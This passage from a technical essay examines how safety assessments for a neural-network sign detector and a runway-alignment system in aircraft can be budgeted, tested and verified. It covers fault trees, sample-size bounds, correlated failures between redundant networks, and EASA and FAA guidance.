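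Pai gives two answers to the objection about hardware. First, fault tree mathematics works with any failure probability and does not need a failure rate over time. Second, the tree serves here to specify what the network must achieve, not to verify that it does. At this stage a probability is only a budget, like the share given to the trim motor's monitor before anyone had built one. Pai defends the binomial formula in the same way. Successive images are not independent, so the formula may be used to set the requirements but not to show that the finished system meets them.

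The second answer is convincing for the preliminary assessment, where analysts routinely work with unmeasured numbers. But it only postpones the problem, because in the final assessment the analysts must replace the budget with evidence, and someone must defend a measured probability for the network. The requirement on single images is also not enough by itself, because a network could meet it and still miss too many signs if its misses came in clusters. Pai therefore also requires the developers to verify the per-sign target on realistic image sequences.

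### What the example leaves out

The calculation covers only situations in which a sign is present, so it leaves out false alarms. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be". The choice of threshold also depends on false alarms. If the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of images of an empty taxiway, then by the same binomial formula the post-processing would confirm a non-existent sign about once in 90,000 sets of twelve images if it needs six detections, and about once in 5,400 if it needs five. An aircraft passes two "No Entry" signs per flight but may taxi for many minutes with none in view, so it has far more opportunities for a false alarm than for a missed sign.

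Pai also assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign. Real airports have many other signs, and a network that distinguishes several types can confuse one with another. The binomial formula allows only two outcomes per image, so Pai suggests replacing it with a multinomial model, which allows more.

The example assumes that the camera always works, is calibrated and firmly mounted, and sends uncorrupted images in the right order. Some camera faults would fit easily into the fault tree as hardware failures with their own rates. Others would also affect other branches of the tree. For example, a camera that has shifted slightly on its mount still delivers clear images, but they may differ from the training data, and the network's miss rate could rise without any part having visibly failed.

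Robustness, the ability to give the right answer despite small disturbances such as noise or glare, is also missing. Researchers usually measure it separately from generalisation. Pai would count both against the same limit, reasoning that failures on disturbed images show a gap in the description of the network's operating conditions. Developers might, for example, reserve 0.03 of the permitted error of 0.124 for disturbed images, leaving 0.094 for ordinary ones. The test requirement of 0.1 would then be too lenient. Pai leaves open how to measure the share due to disturbances, which depends on how often they occur in service.

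## Checking the built system, and where the evidence runs out

Once the braking system exists, analysts replace the budgets in its fault tree with measurements, as they did for the trim motor. For a learned component, the measurements come from learning assurance. Under Objective LM-09 of EASA's concept paper, developers measure the trained model's performance on test data and pass the result to the safety analysts. The developers then repeat the measurement on the version that will run in the aircraft. EASA's safety guidance cites Objective IMP-06 for this second result, but IMP-06 covers only checking that converting the model has not altered its properties. The measurement comes under IMP-08.

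Developers need both results because converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer can change its answers. For example, they may store the network's numbers with fewer digits. If the network reports a sign only when its score exceeds 0.5, and rounding lowers a score from 0.502 to 0.498, the network no longer reports the sign.

The test also checks the margin from the preliminary assessment (Objective LM-14). If the analysts assumed an error rate of 0.8% on new data and the test shows 1.1%, they underestimated the generalisation gap and have to revise the fault tree or the design.

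Under the last of EASA's nine means of compliance, SA-01-9, the applicant verifies that the system meets its safety requirements, including those on independence. To prepare for service, the applicant also decides which data to record (objective SA-02) and sets metrics, target values, alert thresholds and evaluation periods (objective SA-03).

### Twelve images of the same sign

The braking system may miss at most two signs in 10,000. Pai's limit of 0.1 on the network's miss rate per image meets this target if misses in successive images are independent. But the camera takes all twelve images within 1.2 seconds, so misses tend to come together. The same miss rate of 0.1 per image is compatible with very different results:

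| How the misses fall | Share of signs missed | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| One or two for every sign | 0 | Met |
| Independently | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| 1% of signs hidden in all twelve images, other misses independent | 10⁻² | 50 times |
| All twelve images of a sign or none | 0.1 | 500 times |
| Seven images of a sign or none | 0.17 | About 860 times |

Pai's answer is to verify the requirements on real image sequences, with the correlation left in.

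This is the right answer, but it means the per-image requirement is of little use in the final assessment. As the table shows, meeting the requirement guarantees little, and a network can fail it badly and still be safe. A network that missed every second image would still detect each sign six times, which is enough to confirm it. The requirement is useful during development, because a team can measure it on single pictures long before it has film of thousands of signs, but the number in the fault tree has to come from the per-sign test.

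### How much testing is enough

Pai calculates the number of test images for the per-image requirement with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true value:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerance and δ is the acceptable probability that the measured rate is wrong by more than ε. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 10⁻³. With these values, Hoeffding's inequality gives 26,393 images. This number is conservative because the inequality holds for any distribution. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, gives about 6,800.

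The formula works for test images because the developers finished the network before showing it any of them. Its true miss rate is then a fixed number, and each image is a fresh draw. Training images are different, since the training process settled on this network, out of all the possible ones, because it did well on those very images. The bound must therefore hold for all N networks that training could have produced, which adds a term:

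n ≥ [ln N + ln(2/δ)] / (2ε²)

Even a tiny network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, which raises n to 77 million. The first formula cannot give the size of the training set without the extra term, although Pai suggests it can. The term also matters for test data if developers reuse them. A team that tries ten networks on the same test images and keeps the best needs about 34,400 images instead of 26,393.

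Hoeffding's inequality is impractical for the per-sign target. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, it would require 380 million signs. A test with no failures at all needs far fewer. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and this falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A failure-free test of that length therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below p:

| Target | Failure-free test | Equivalent |
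|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign | 15,000 signs | 7,500 flights |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (major) | 3 × 10⁵ hours | 34 years of continuous running |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (hazardous) | 3 × 10⁷ hours | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (catastrophic) | 3 × 10⁹ hours | 340,000 years |

The test in the first row is feasible, but the 15,000 signs must be independent, and passing the same sign again in the same light adds little evidence. The test is also strict, because a network with a miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowed rate, would still miss at least one of the 15,000 signs slightly more than half the time. If the analysts allow one miss, they need about 23,700 signs. If the developers retrain the network after a miss, they must start counting again because it is a new network.

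Flying the hours in the last row is not feasible, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years. Simulators run faster, but they only test the network on simulated images.

Conventional software faces the same limit, and regulators accept development assurance in place of a measured rate. Development assurance is weaker for neural networks. Coverage tests show whether testing has exercised all of a program's code, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that these tests lose their value for networks because a single input can exercise every neuron.

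### Why a second channel helps less than expected

Redundancy can reduce the testing needed, but how much depends on how independently the channels fail. For one channel, 3,000 failure-free trials are enough to show a failure rate of one in 1,000 uses. Two such channels would fail together once in a million uses if their failures were independent. If they share a tenth of their failures, they fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times more often.

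Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?*, give a formula for two equally reliable channels:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Here p is the failure probability of each channel and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. This correlation was measured for pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. It was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs when both networks learned from the same images, and about 0.58 and 0.65 when each had its own training images. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.58, a second channel would reduce a failure rate of 10⁻³ only to about 6 × 10⁻⁴.

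Errors coincided almost completely on the images where the two networks were most confident, so comparing their outputs would help least there. Penalising shared errors during training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough to give the full benefit of redundancy.

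The networks in the main comparison got between 9% and 34% of the images wrong, far more than an aircraft system could tolerate. The correlation might be lower for better networks or for physically different sensors, such as a camera and a radar, but EASA would expect an applicant to show this. Two channels that each fail with probability 10⁻³ can support a claim of 10⁻⁶ only if their correlation is no more than about 10⁻³. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing this takes roughly as many trials as testing the pair directly, about three million.

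Separately written programs also tend to fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Redundancy can still improve reliability. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring this improvement as a fraction of the improvement that independent failures would give. By that measure, the two channels that share a tenth of their failures achieve 90% of the possible gain, yet they fail together a hundred times too often. The measure is therefore a poor guide where the target failure rate is very low.

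### When the test data do not match service

These sample sizes also assume that each condition is as common in the test data as in service. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this assumption can matter, using small networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from simulated camera images. A network trained only on morning images had a mean squared error of 2.3 on new morning images and 103 on night images, a difference that testing on more morning images would not have revealed.

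Developers can guard against this by testing each condition separately and weighting the results by how often it occurs in service. EASA also asks them to confirm that the test data cover the whole operational design domain and to evaluate performance for every pair of its parameters. Testing pairs is achievable because ten parameters with five ranges each give 1,125 pairs of ranges, compared with almost ten million full combinations. Pairwise testing can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, wet tarmac and a tilted sign.

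Conditions can also change after approval, as airports replace signs, airlines revise their schedules and lenses age. The failure probability depends on the mix of inputs, so Pai advises considering how long that mix will last. EASA suggests updating the original safety assessment with data from service. For aircraft, it proposes handling the alert thresholds like certification maintenance requirements, the mandatory periodic checks that reveal hidden hardware failures. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said an AI-based traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service.

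For the braking system, the first difficulty is detecting missed signs, because the system has no record of a sign it missed. It could find them by comparing its log with an airport map. A fleet that makes 500 flights a day passes 1,000 signs a day and, at the target rate, misses six a month. An alert threshold of twelve misses a month would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the true miss rate doubled, the alert would trigger in the first month only about half the time.

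The per-image requirement can also serve as an early warning, because a change would show up sooner in the miss rate per image. Even if the twelve images of a sign are counted as one, a rise from 10% to 13% would be noticeable within a day.

Counting failures in service is reasonable when they are minor. If a failure could be catastrophic, the first one recorded might be an accident, so the operator would have to watch for precursors such as disagreements between channels.

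### Evidence for more critical functions

Paul and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, studied for the FAA how one might argue for a learned component at level A, which EASA's cap excludes. Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate unit with an input filter and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. The hazard assessment, which follows ARP4761, classes both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic.

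The argument does not rest on a failure rate. It uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for software that existing standards do not fit. Developers must show that a product has three properties:

- Intent: the requirements correctly and completely express what the product should do.
- Correctness: the product meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
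- Innocuity: any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can tell which of a network's neurons are needed to meet the requirements. Paul and colleagues instead treat any network behaviour that could contribute to a hazard as a failure condition, including a wrong answer on an ordinary image. Each failure condition needs a requirement that mitigates it, either on the component or on the equipment that receives its output. For wrong answers, they require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

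This requirement does not cover the most dangerous case, in which the networks agree on a wrong position and the system announces nothing. The correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured make that a serious possibility. An announcement also needs someone to act on it, and one of the study's two scenarios has no human supervisor. Paul and colleagues describe the redundancy as a simple example and acknowledge other ways to catch wrong answers.

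A fault tree needs the probability that an estimate is wrong enough to steer the aircraft off the runway, and the study's test results do not provide it either. The network chosen for the study was trained on 179,327 images taken in four lighting conditions. Its mean squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night, but an average error does not give that probability. All the images came from a simulated camera on the right wing, on a single simulated runway.

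The study therefore offers the structure of an argument, but most of the evidence is still missing. Paul and colleagues list several open questions, including how to quantify a model's failure probability, test whether data are representative and detect a model's failures in flight. The innocuity argument also depends on analysts having found every failure condition, which they concede is hard to prove.

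A second FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor switches from the learned component to a backup if necessary, much as in the taxiing aid. The monitor must still be able to detect a wrong answer. The report recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and concludes that safety assurance must advance significantly before AI systems can be used in safety-critical roles.

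The FAA has already agreed on what evidence it will accept for a much less critical function. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe a small level D Collins network that recommends a cruising level to the pilot. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved this approach in an issue paper, its means of settling new certification questions case by case. The network does the job of a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so the developers can use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for as many test inputs as they like. Developers have no such algorithm for camera images of a runway or a sign.
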